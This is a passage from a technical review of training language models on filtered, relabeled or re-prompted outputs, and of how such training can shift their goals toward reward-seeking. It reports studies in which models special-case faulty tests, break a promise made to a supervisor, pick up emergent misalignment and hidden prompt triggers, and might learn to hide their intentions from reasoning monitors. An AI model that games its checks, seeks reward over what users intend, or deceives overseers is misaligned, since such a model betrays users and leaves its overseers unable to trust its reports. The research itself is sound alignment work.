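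so filtering helps exactly when correct answers are more likely to pass than incorrect ones. If half of a model's answers are right, and it approves 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, then 0.45/0.75, or 60%, of the kept answers are right.

The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are probably much better judges. On mathematics problems, the smallest models were no more accurate over the answers they approved than over all their answers, so their grading was no better than chance. Larger models did better, and the gap between the two accuracies, as a share of the possible improvement, grew with pretraining compute. On factual questions the gap was below one percentage point at every size tested, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognize it either. On small sudoku puzzles only the largest models benefited, but one of them was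 8.8% accurate over all its answers and 25.8% accurate over those it approved.

When Song and colleagues repeated the process on grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The 60% example shows why. If the model consistently accepts or rejects a given answer, then after a perfect fit it generates only answers that it accepts. Further filtering removes nothing, and the remaining 40% are wrong answers that pass its own check. Pass@$k$ fell for large $k$ in these experiments too, which Song and colleagues attribute to the model's failure to recognize rare correct answers.

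Self-checking is more useful with an outside source of truth. Strozzi trained a second version of the same small model as a critic, on programs the interpreter had labeled. The critic had to choose among programs that all fit the two visible examples. Where the candidates disagreed on the hidden examples, its choice was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 53.3% for a simple rule that ignored the critic. Strozzi used the critic only to pick answers, not in the training loop, so its errors never entered the training data.

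When a model checks its own answers instead of using an answer key, the training objective becomes producing answers that the model rates highly. Whether those answers are also correct depends on how good a judge the model was at the start. For instance, a model that overrates confident writing would train itself to write confidently. Song and colleagues found a related bias when they had models score their own answers from 1 to 10. The most common score was always 10.

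### Filtering compared with reinforcement learning

Filtering throws the failures away, and reinforcement learning uses them. This sounds like a fundamental difference, but the first step of training is nearly the same. The direction that raises the pass rate fastest is

$$\nabla Z(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,c(x,y)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x),$$

and the right-hand side is the average update from training on the answers that pass. Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, brings the failures in. This makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction, apart from some rescaling. The methods diverge as a filtering round continues, because the kept answers stay fixed while the model changes.

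Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found a correspondingly small difference in practice between filtering and GRPO. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with four answers per problem in each round. Plain filtering averaged 52.3% accuracy on three benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 56.3%. Correcting the filtered updates for changes in the model since it generated the answers raised filtering to 56.1%. On a smaller model, the corrected version scored 27.6% and GRPO 28.4%.

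Filtering learned faster than GRPO in the first 100 to 200 steps, but the model's outputs quickly became more uniform, which limited its exploration, and GRPO overtook it. One plausible reason is that filtering keeps training on problems the model already solves every time, which makes the correct answers it happened to write more common at the expense of other correct answers. GRPO makes no update when all the answers to a problem pass or all of them fail.

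The evidence on whether to train on failures is mixed. Xiong and colleagues found that training on problems where every answer was wrong can do significant harm, and that most of GRPO's advantage over a simpler algorithm comes from skipping them. By contrast, Nie and colleagues found that a fixed penalty for wrong answers did far better than a rule that skips such problems. The two experiments used different models and problem sets, and neither result explains the other.

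Training on failed answers too does not protect a model from a bad checker. In the first round of the shortcut example, the average reward is 0.37. A hack gets an advantage of +0.63. Honest work gets +0.63 when it passes and −0.37 when it fails, which averages −0.07. Reinforcement learning would make honest work less likely and the hack more likely, just as filtering does, and in *Countdown-Code* hacking increased under GRPO.

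### When a skew in coverage changes the goal

If the checker is accurate, a skew toward easy problems doesn't change the goal the model is trained toward. Every kept answer still solves its problem, and the best possible policy for each problem is unchanged. A model trained on such data may be poor at hard problems, but its failed answers are still attempts to solve them. Strozzi's model, for example, lost the ability to find some correct programs, but its training rewarded no aim other than finding correct programs.

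With a faulty checker, the same skew can change the model's objective, because cheating then has the greatest advantage on hard problems. If the answers that pass include some that a developer would reject after reading them, extra samples and extra rounds both move the model toward whatever those answers have in common.

Coverage can also affect which goal the model learns when every kept answer is correct, if the missing problems are the only ones that distinguish two goals. Even a small share of such problems can make a large difference, as it did in CoinRun. Suppose 2% of a language model's training problems distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, and the model passes these 5% of the time and the rest 90% of the time. After filtering, the distinguishing problems make up about 0.1% of the data, so the model trains almost entirely on problems where the two goals agree. None of the filtering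 experiments above varied coverage alone and then checked which goal the model followed.

A model can also learn a habit that earns reward without ever aiming at reward. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a toy mathematical model, separates such habits from reasoning about what will earn reward, and proposes that more varied training favors the reasoning. The formula for repeated selection suggests why. If a trick works in only one of twenty environments, selection strengthens it only there, but selection can strengthen reasoning about reward in all twenty.

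*Countdown-Code* offers some evidence that cheating learned in training can generalize beyond a single trick. Khalifa and colleagues gave their trained models ordinary programming problems with a few visible tests. A model judge classed 38% of the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solutions that passed these tests as cheating, up from 3% before any of the training. The models also cheated differently, often writing code that returned the expected outputs for the visible cases instead of rewriting the test. But the prompts in both settings told the model that it would be rewarded only if the tests passed, so a model that had learned to take this sentence literally would behave the same as one that aims to pass tests whatever the prompt says.

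## Training under a different prompt from the one that produced the output

A developer can train a model on an answer exactly as the model wrote it but change the prompt in front of it. STaR does this when it deletes the answer hint, and developers do it to build the effects of a system prompt into the weights. The answer remains just as correct, but the original prompt also affects parts of the output that a checker doesn't examine. Training under a different prompt can turn those effects into default behaviour.

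### Honest answers, more hacking

In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (August 2025), Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner used coding problems with visible test cases, one of which expected a wrong output. For example, one function had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0, so a correct program would fail it. They counted a solution as a hack if it contained a special case for any of the tests.

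1. GPT-4o-mini wrote reasoning and code under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests, even by special-casing, or go unrewarded. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem and kept one honest solution wherever there was one. A language model judged which solutions were hacks, and Azarbal caught two or three that it had missed. The final set had 146 examples.
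3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples, once with the system prompt in place and once without it.
4. They measured hacking on held-out problems of the same kind.

They also ran both versions of the training on hacks alone.

| Solutions used for training | System prompt kept | System prompt removed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest only | Hacking falls | Hacking rises |
| Hacks only | Hacking rises | Hacking rises most |

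Training on honest solutions with the prompt removed was almost as harmful as training on hacks with the prompt kept. One commenter found this comparison misleading, because a model trained on hacks under a prompt requesting them may mostly learn to follow the prompt. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the top row, where only the prompt differs.

An unreliable judge is unlikely to explain the effect. The researchers checked by hand, and they had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed.

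*Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that "hacker" here means a model that hardcodes its solutions to pass incorrect tests. The fine-tuning used no reward, so the experiment shows a stronger tendency to special-case, which isn't the same as a desire for reward.

### What the filter left in

The filter checked only the code, not the reasoning before it. In its reasoning, the model mentioned test cases in 50% of the final training examples, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and identified a test as incorrect in 20%. In the smallest-number problem, the model noticed the wrong test, considered a conditional to work around it, and then wrote the correct function. Most of the reasoning was less suspicious. Of ten examples Azarbal sampled at random, seven looked innocent, two suspicious, and one borderline.

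An example with invented numbers shows how such reasoning gets through. Suppose that under the encouraging prompt the model talks about passing tests in 60% of its attempts and hacks in 40% of those, while it hacks in 10% of the others. The overall hack rate is then 28%, as in the experiment. As with any filter, the share of test talk among the honest attempts is its old share times its pass rate, divided by the overall pass rate:

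$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.6}{0.72} = 0.5.$$

The filter removes every hack but only lowers the share of test talk from 60% to 50%.

Suppose that under a neutral prompt the original model talks about tests in only 10% of attempts, hacks in 40% of those, and never hacks otherwise, so its overall hack rate is 4%. If training raises the share of attempts with test talk to 50%, the honest endings must cut the hack rate after such talk from 40% to 8% or less, or the model will hack more than before.

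Every training example ends honestly, so a model that fitted the data perfectly would never hack on these problems. The increase in hacking therefore comes from how the model generalizes from a few examples, not from a shift in the optimum of training. One commenter suggested that training changes a model's style of reasoning more easily than its final answers, and that the answers then change to match the reasoning.

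If this account is right, the result should also depend on how the model behaved before training. Suppose a model initially talks about tests in 90% of attempts and hacks in 40% of those, for a hack rate of 36%. If training on the same data lowers its test talk to 50% of attempts, and it still hacks in 40% of those, its hack rate falls to 20%. The researchers found this pattern when they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions with the system prompt removed. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high hack rates. Every model hacked more after this training than after training on the same solutions with the prompt kept.

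Another commenter guessed that much longer training on the honest solutions would push hacking below its starting rate in any model. That seems plausible, since more training should also teach the model to write honest code after talking about tests, but the post doesn't report a longer run.

### Traits that pass through a filter

The honest solutions might also carry a less visible trace of the prompt. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs through signals that a reader wouldn't connect with the trait. The researchers expected such signals to have little effect on a different base model, so the increase in GPT-4o suggests that the effect isn't purely subliminal. Hidden signals may still have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, which produced the data and showed the strongest effect.

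The most informative missing test is to train on the code alone, without the reasoning. If hacking still rose, the code itself would have to be causing the increase, but if it didn't, the written reasoning would be the likely cause of the original rise. Most commenters expected the rise to disappear, and Azarbal agreed that the test would be valuable, as would rewriting the reasoning before training.

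A third explanation is the selection of problems. On problems that are hard to hack, the model may at most talk about a hack without carrying it out. A filter that drops the problems that are easy to hack would leave a dataset with a larger share of such solutions. Sampling ten solutions per problem weakens this explanation considerably. Even if the model hacks a problem 70% of the time, the chance of at least one honest solution in ten is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97%. At a hack rate of 90%, it is still 65%.

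The commenter who proposed this explanation predicted that removing solutions that state an intention to pass tests would at least halve the effect in other models. Azarbal predicted that halving the mentions of tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the others. The lower figure for GPT-4o-mini allows for a hidden signal in that model, but both figures are forecasts.

Filtering the reasoning has its own drawback if developers make it a regular part of training. Azarbal noted that developers could take the result as a reason to train against a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for suspicious intentions. Safety researchers generally discourage this because the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of dropping them.

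### Does training reinforce reasons?

Turner sees the experiment as support for the older idea that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. On this view, when the researchers selected the right actions, they also strengthened the wrong reasons for them, which affected what the model did later. Turner had used this idea to propose the research but had not predicted the exact result.

Some readers replied that researchers studying goal misgeneralization had already warned about models that earn reward for the wrong reasons. But in that research, the CoinRun agent's habit of running right earned it reward in every training level, whereas Azarbal and colleagues' model learned to talk about faulty tests even though such talk didn't help a solution get through their filter.

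The comment *RL generalization is controlled by why the policy took an action* makes a more precise objection. It argues that the experiment tests whether what a model writes in its reasoning affects how it generalizes, but not whether the internal causes of its text do. Training makes the recorded text more likely through whatever change to the network is easiest, which may not strengthen the computation that originally produced the text.

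The results with other models support this objection. GPT-4o did not carry out the computations that produced GPT-4o-mini's solutions, but training on the text still increased its hacking, so written reasoning seems to be enough to cause the increase. Testing the second claim would require identical text with different internal causes, and the subliminal explanation comes closest to that here.

The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today. They worry that any training procedure that makes a model reason more about hacking could also make it hack more, no matter how accurately the checker detects hacks. The evidence comes from one small coding task and its multiple-choice variant, so it's unclear how widely the finding applies.

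### Inoculation prompting

The opposite edit adds a request for bad behaviour to the training prompt and removes it when people use the model. Two groups arrived at this idea independently and published it in October 2025 as inoculation prompting. The aim is for the model to learn something useful from flawed data without showing the flaw by default.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues first tried the method with harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered unrelated questions in English, still often in capitals. A prompt about capitals had the reverse effect.

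They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more broadly. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may express hostility to humans. In three such settings, inoculating the models by training them with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and showed it without the prompt.

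Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, in the other *Inoculation Prompting*, tested four kinds of flawed data on small models.

| Model | Flaw in the training data | Request added during training | Behaviour without the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B base | Code that works only on the visible test | Write code that passes only that test | Less hacking and more correct solutions |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Restaurant reviews that mention ambiance always have high scores | Score reviews about ambiance higher | The best prompt recovers most of the lost accuracy |
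| Gemma 2B Instruct | The user's proposed answer is always right, and the model praises it | Behave as if the user is right | Less agreement with wrong answers |
| Qwen 2 7B base | Forum replies that are persuasive but abusive | Write a mean reply | Less abuse with four of five prompts |

The comparisons are with ordinary training on the same data. In the coding experiment, two of the four inoculation prompts also left the model better than it was before training, although every training example was a hack. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model could still learn from the hacks to follow instructions and write valid code.

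In the Gemma experiment, the goals "agree with the user" and "agree when the user is right" call for the same behaviour in every training example, just as reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level do in CoinRun. But a language model can already follow a request to treat the user as right, so adding that request to the prompt can change which goal it learns, even if the user is right in every example.

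The prompt's wording can matter a great deal. One prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution was right, and replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Developers also have to know which flaw to inoculate against, and they may miss a subtle one.

### Why asking for a trait might prevent it

Tan and colleagues propose that requesting the trait makes it less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change generally. The usual training loss for a token with probability $p$ is $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to the network's score for that token has size $1-p$. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 under a neutral prompt, the gradient has size 0.99. If a request for Spanish raises the probability to 0.90, the size falls to 0.10.

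There is fairly good evidence for this. In four comparisons, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly a prompt brought out the bad behaviour before training and how well it worked as an inoculation. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, but a similar prompt about Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well.

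But reduced surprise can't be the whole explanation. The inoculation prompts reduced the hacking Qwen 2 learned, even though none of them made it hack before training. The model may also tie whatever it learns to the training prompt, so that the behaviour weakens without it. This would happen even with an irrelevant prompt. Irrelevant prompts did much worse in both groups' experiments, so the meaning of the request clearly matters, but the two mechanisms could operate together.

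In reinforcement learning, a request for bad behaviour in the prompt can affect the outputs as well as the update, because the model generates its own training data. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, cite a report by MacDiarmid and colleagues that inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production training. They also warn that the prompt can lead the model to explore more bad strategies. Generating outputs without the request and then training on them with it avoids this problem. This is the reverse of the edit in the perfect-labels experiment. Azarbal and colleagues have tried this method, and Tan and colleagues describe it as effective against gaming of the training objective.

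### The trait is still there

Inoculation makes a trait less common by default, but the right prompt can often still elicit it. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on five sets of harmful advice, with an inoculation prompt about being malicious and evil. The model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt.

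Even prompts that ask for nothing bad can bring out misalignment in models inoculated on insecure code. Tan and colleagues found this with "You write *secure* code", and Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found it in GPT-4.1 with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The second prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code, so the training must have created the association between the prompt and misalignment.

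Another of their experiments used 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as the 90 answers. When training used the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the models did so no more than 1% of the time when they had no system prompt. But the rate was close to 100% when the inoculation prompt was present, and it was substantial even under "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

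These results varied widely between training runs. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt, about well-known twentieth-century people, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back.

Kwon and colleagues looked for what makes a prompt a trigger. They measured how similar the network's internal activity just before its answer was to its average activity on the inoculated training examples. Across prompts, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the prompts' texts. In a second experiment, where the suppressed trait was writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. So a prompt can be a trigger because the network processes it much as it processed the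 training examples, even if the words look unrelated. However, the finding is correlational and covers only two sizes of one model.

Training a model on its own outputs reduces the problem in some cases. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers with the prompt kept. The same prompt later produced misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Similar but benign prompts no longer produced any misaligned answers. But training Qwen3-32B on its own outputs didn't substantially help. The researchers also found that conditional misalignment increased as the training data became less probable under the model, which fits the account based on surprise.

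Inoculation can also make a model more likely to misbehave on request. Wichers and colleagues saw this in two of the six models they tested. One of the two, Qwen 2.5 7B base, hacked more when told to and complied more often with harmful requests in general.

### Removing the trigger after training

Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the network. They train one adapter to produce only the bad trait and freeze it. They then train a second adapter, with the first still attached, on data containing both the good and the bad trait. After training, they discard the first adapter and keep the second. Because the first adapter already supplies the bad trait during training, the second is pushed less toward learning it. The method uses no special prompt, so a prompt is less likely to become a trigger.

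Riché and colleagues looked for surprising backdoors, prompts that bring out the bad trait without asking for it. In three setups, they tried prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, reused its keywords or referred to the subject of the training data. Models trained with inoculation prompting showed the bad trait under all four kinds. The researchers found no backdoors added by the basic adapter method. An automated auditor also searched for harmful prompts over 20 conversations per model and found none that made the adapter-trained models significantly worse than the original model. The researchers call this weak evidence, since other triggers may exist.

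Adapters also work where a prompt can't bring out the trait. In one setup, the training data contained answers in French encoded with a letter-shifting cipher. The model couldn't use the cipher on request, so inoculation prompting failed to stop it from learning the cipher. With the adapters, the model learned French without reliably learning the cipher.

The basic method's drawback is that it also preserves less of the desired trait than inoculation prompting does. Two variants, which let training adjust how strongly the first adapter acts, keep more of that trait but bring back some backdoors. The adapter methods had the best trade-offs on average across nine setups, but the confidence intervals are too wide to tell how large the advantage is.

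A random adapter of the same size gave no protection, so the adapter has to contain a learned trait. An adapter trained on an irrelevant trait gave some protection, but also weakened the desired trait. This suggests that behaviour can become tied to an adapter in the same way it can become tied to a prompt.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) use the inoculation prompt on all the training data except a small set of examples that show the desired trait without the bad one. They assume that a developer can identify these clean examples, which make up 5% of the data in their main experiments. They repeat the clean examples until they fill a quarter of the training positions, and pair them with varied prompts that don't ask for the bad trait. In six setups, models trained this way showed the bad trait less often than models trained with ordinary inoculation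 when the prompt didn't request it, and they kept more of the desired trait on average.

Repetition accounts for only part of the gain. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the same clean examples just as often but kept the inoculation prompt on all of them, the results were worse than with varied prompts. The varied prompts give the model direct practice at behaving well when nobody has asked it to behave badly, which ordinary inoculation never provides.

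Flawed examples mistakenly included in the clean set substantially increase the bad trait under ordinary prompts, because nothing in their prompts asks for it. Clean examples that wrongly receive the inoculation prompt do little harm, so a developer who is unsure about an example should inoculate it. Replacing half of the flawed answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones roughly halved the trait's strength under that prompt, but users could still elicit it by asking directly.

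## Testing whether a model's goal has moved

A model that aims to do the task and one that aims to satisfy the checker get the same score whenever the checker is right. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that sees it could hardcode unit tests to pass, reasons that a grader would probably catch this, and refrains. Although the model behaves as its developers intended, Meinke counts it as reward-seeking because it worked out what would earn a high reward and acted on that. It might behave differently if it expected no grader to notice.

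A reward-seeking model can do well on safety tests because they have graders too. To distinguish it from a model that tries to serve the user, a test needs a checker that rewards something different from what the user wants. If the prompt states this conflict, capable models may recognize the setup. GPT-5.5 treated one such prompt as a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style. Counting how often a model mentions graders in its reasoning is also unreliable, since a model can act on a belief without writing it down.

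### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The most direct test so far comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They teach two copies of a model opposite facts about its grader, then see how far the copies' behaviour differs:

1. The researchers describe two imaginary worlds. In one, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer explicit loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
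2. A language model expands each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents describe what the parties prefer but not how AI models respond, so that a copy can't simply imitate what it reads.
3. Each copy trains on the documents from one world, about 20 million tokens.
4. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

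Let $p$ be the rate of comprehensions in the copy that learned that the grader prefers them and the other party prefers loops, and let $q$ be the rate in the copy that learned the reverse. The measure is the gap in log-odds,

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A positive gap means that the model agrees with the grader. The log-odds scale keeps gaps comparable when a feature is already very common or very rare.

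The test includes a second party because of a problem in early trials. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law prefers comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse European law, and used comprehensions. A model whose goal is to serve users could likewise infer their preferences from the grader's. Giving the two parties opposite preferences blocks that inference.

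Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints (saved versions) from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They used three neutral choices of coding style and four parties, which were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European regulation. This required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's lead over every other party grew from early to late checkpoints. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the later checkpoints hadn't just become more responsive to whatever the documents described.

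In a second experiment, the documents put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to complete its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap in log-odds |
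|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents, so the documents didn't create the dishonesty. Once the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise only 9% of the time, even though it also believed that its developers wanted the opposite. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

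The method also picked out two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. For the one based on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on comprehensions was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 for the unmodified model. Højmark and colleagues note that these results match Redwood's view of how strongly each model had internalized hacking.

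The results have limits, most of which the researchers state themselves. They apply only to the kinds of task tested, and the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main coding evaluations. The models often failed to recall the documents in some environments, so a small gap there may reflect forgetting. An unnoticed difference between the sets of documents could also favour one party. The test can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. Both sets of honesty documents pushed promise-breaking on the early checkpoint well below its starting rate, probably because they made honesty more salient in general.

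In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the test may work less well on that model. Either way, the o3 result describes one training run and can't be generalized to all reinforcement learning.

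### An equation for traits that spread

The belief test can show that a tendency has grown, but not what in the training made it grow. Apollo Research's framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, is meant to let researchers check explanations that have so far been mostly qualitative. A separate paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026), derives an exact equation for how a trait changes in a single update.

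A trait here is anything that someone can score in a prompt and its answer. For example, $s$ might be 1 if the answer cheats and 0 if it doesn't. Let $T$ be the average score over everything the model writes, and let $\omega$ be the probability of a given answer after the update divided by its probability before. Then

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

In words, a trait becomes more common if the update raises the probability of answers with the trait more than that of answers without it. The second term, which covers changes in the score of the same answer, is zero for traits visible in the text, since an answer that contains cheating still contains it after the update. Biologists call this the Price equation and use it to describe how a trait's average changes between generations.

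In the earlier shortcut example, the model cheated in 10% of its attempts, and 37% of all attempts passed. One round of filtering multiplies the probability of a cheating attempt by 1/0.37, or 2.7. The covariance is 0.1 × 2.7 − 0.1 = 0.17, which takes cheating from 10% to 27%, as before.

The equation holds for any update because $\omega$ is defined by the update's result, so nobody can compute $\omega$ without the updated model. The equation still shows that a trait can spread without helping to earn reward, as long as it tends to occur in the answers that training makes more likely. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. In a toy problem with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, they rewarded only quality. A trait positively correlated with quality became more common, and a negatively correlated one became rarer.

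The next experiment trained a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint about which option someone else had suggested, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint's influence was measured by comparing how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint named it and when the hint named a different wrong answer. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. The sum of the covariance over the updates closely matched the measured change in the hint's influence.

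When hints were 50% accurate, giving the right answer and following the hint conflicted on half the training questions, yet the model still learned to follow the hint. By contrast, moving the coin in 2% of levels helped the CoinRun agent a great deal. The results probably differ because such a small model scored better by copying the hint than by doing the sum. Once it copies nearly every hint, all eight answers in a group fail whenever the hint is wrong, and a group-relative rule produces no update when every answer in a group fails. Training cases that separate two goals can only help if the model sometimes succeeds by pursuing the right one.

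### Why variety can favour reward-seeking

Varied training usually makes a narrow proxy less useful, but it may make reward-seeking more useful. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diversity it needs, roughly following a power law. Apollo Research's framework similarly predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, variety favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

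Suppose that in each environment a model uses a trick specific to that environment in 5% of its attempts, reasons about the grader in 0.1%, and works normally in the rest. Attempts that use the trick or reason about the grader always pass, and normal attempts pass half the time. Each round of selection then doubles the odds of the trick and of the reasoning, relative to normal work. Assume also that when reasoning about the grader becomes more common in one environment, it becomes more common in all of them, while a trick becomes more common only where the model learned it.

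| Ten rounds of training | Local trick | Reasoning about the grader | Normal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one environment | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| One round in each of ten environments | 5% | 49% | 46% |

The amount of training is the same in both rows. In the second row, the odds of each trick double once, while the odds of the reasoning double ten times.

The example favours reward-seeking because it assumes that normal work never improves. Real skills, such as arithmetic, also carry over between environments, and varied environments strengthen them. If normal work improved until it passed as often as reasoning about the grader, selection would no longer favour that reasoning.

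More variety also can't remove reward-seeking the way moving the coin removed the habit of running right. Putting the coin on the left penalizes an agent that runs right, but not one that finds out what the level rewards and does it. Højmark and colleagues point out that a policy that correctly anticipates the grader gets full reward in every new environment, so training has nothing to penalize.

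### What carries over to relabeled records

Soubki and colleagues' equation applies unchanged to relabeling, because it makes no assumption about why an update changed the probabilities. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes that a pattern of thinking spreads to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected, and that initially likely patterns have an advantage. In reinforcement learning, high reward gets a pattern selected, but in hindsight relabeling the editor can turn a failure into a training example, so a pattern can spread without satisfying the original checker.

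The prediction about reward-seeking should therefore apply best to methods where a judge still scores the model's attempts. Xu and colleagues' vision-language model scores every robot attempt against the new instruction, so a policy that learned to aim for high scores from that judge would gain on every relabeled task. Training a model to copy runs under new labels gives much less advantage to reasoning about a grader. It favours patterns of behaviour that often lead to something the editor can describe as an achievement, and these are more likely to involve pursuing easy goals than trying to satisfy a grader.

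The prompts a developer uses to measure a trait also matter. In the perfect-labels example, filtering made talk of tests rarer in the data, yet training on that data could make such talk more common under a neutral prompt. A covariance computed on the data before and after filtering would therefore have the wrong sign. Soubki and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the covariance on fresh answers to held-out prompts.

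Højmark and colleagues provide some evidence that training on edited records can change whose wishes a model follows. To validate their test, they needed models with known loyalties. They made each one by having gpt-oss-120b work under an instruction to serve a particular party, keeping the runs whose final action did so, removing the instruction, and having the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that party were its own goal. They then fine-tuned the model on the edited runs. This method combines three kinds of edit (filtering, removing the instruction and rewriting the reasoning), and the fine-tuning used no reward.

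On short Python tasks, each of the three resulting models sided with the party it had learned to serve. On comprehensions, the model trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. The training to please users was less successful, as that model still leaned slightly toward the grader on the other three evaluations, though less than the original gpt-oss-120b did. The researchers designed these edits to instil a loyalty and ran the training in workspaces where the parties disagreed. Ordinary relabeling is not designed for that, so the result shows that edited records can instil a loyalty, but not that they usually do.

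### A controlled comparison

To find out whether ordinary relabeling moves a model's goal, researchers would have to train several versions of one starting model on the same pool of attempts, with equal compute, including the compute spent on relabeling. Four versions would separate the main explanations:

| Version | Instruction in each record | Mix of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The one the model received | As commanded |
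| Relabeled | Written to fit what happened | Whatever the model achieved |
| Rebalanced | Written to fit what happened | Resampled to match the commanded mix |
| Shuffled | Taken from a different relabeled attempt | Same as relabeled |

A difference between the relabeled and rebalanced versions would point to coverage, and a difference between the rebalanced and original versions would point to the edit itself. The shuffled version controls for the extra training text. The model should fail the tasks often but not always, so that there are enough successes to resample.

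Models trained with and without relabeling usually can't be matched on both compute and scores, because relabeling is supposed to make learning faster. A model that is better at its tasks may also cheat less because it can succeed without cheating. Researchers should therefore save checkpoints throughout training and compare the models twice, once at equal compute and once at equal scores. In the equal-score comparison, scores should match on each type of task, since equal averages can hide a large gap on rare goals.

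The first test would use goals that the editor seldom writes. It could show whether Li and colleagues' household agent lacked the skill to put away two objects or just stopped after the first. The researchers could start the agent with one of the two objects already in place, so that the remaining work is a chore it can do. If the relabeled version stops without putting away the second object more often than the original version does, it has probably learned to treat the easier goal as the one in the command.

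Another test would use tasks where a model can pass the checker without doing what the user intended. Some tasks should record passes and real solutions separately, as *Countdown-Code* does, so that cheating is visible. The researchers could also run the contrastive-belief test on each version of the model and compare the gaps, $\Delta_{\text{relabeled}} - \Delta_{\text{original}}$. Any tendency to favor the grader in the starting model affects both versions, so it should largely cancel. A vague instruction such as "tidy up", with easy and rare goals equally within reach, would test whether the model has a new default goal.

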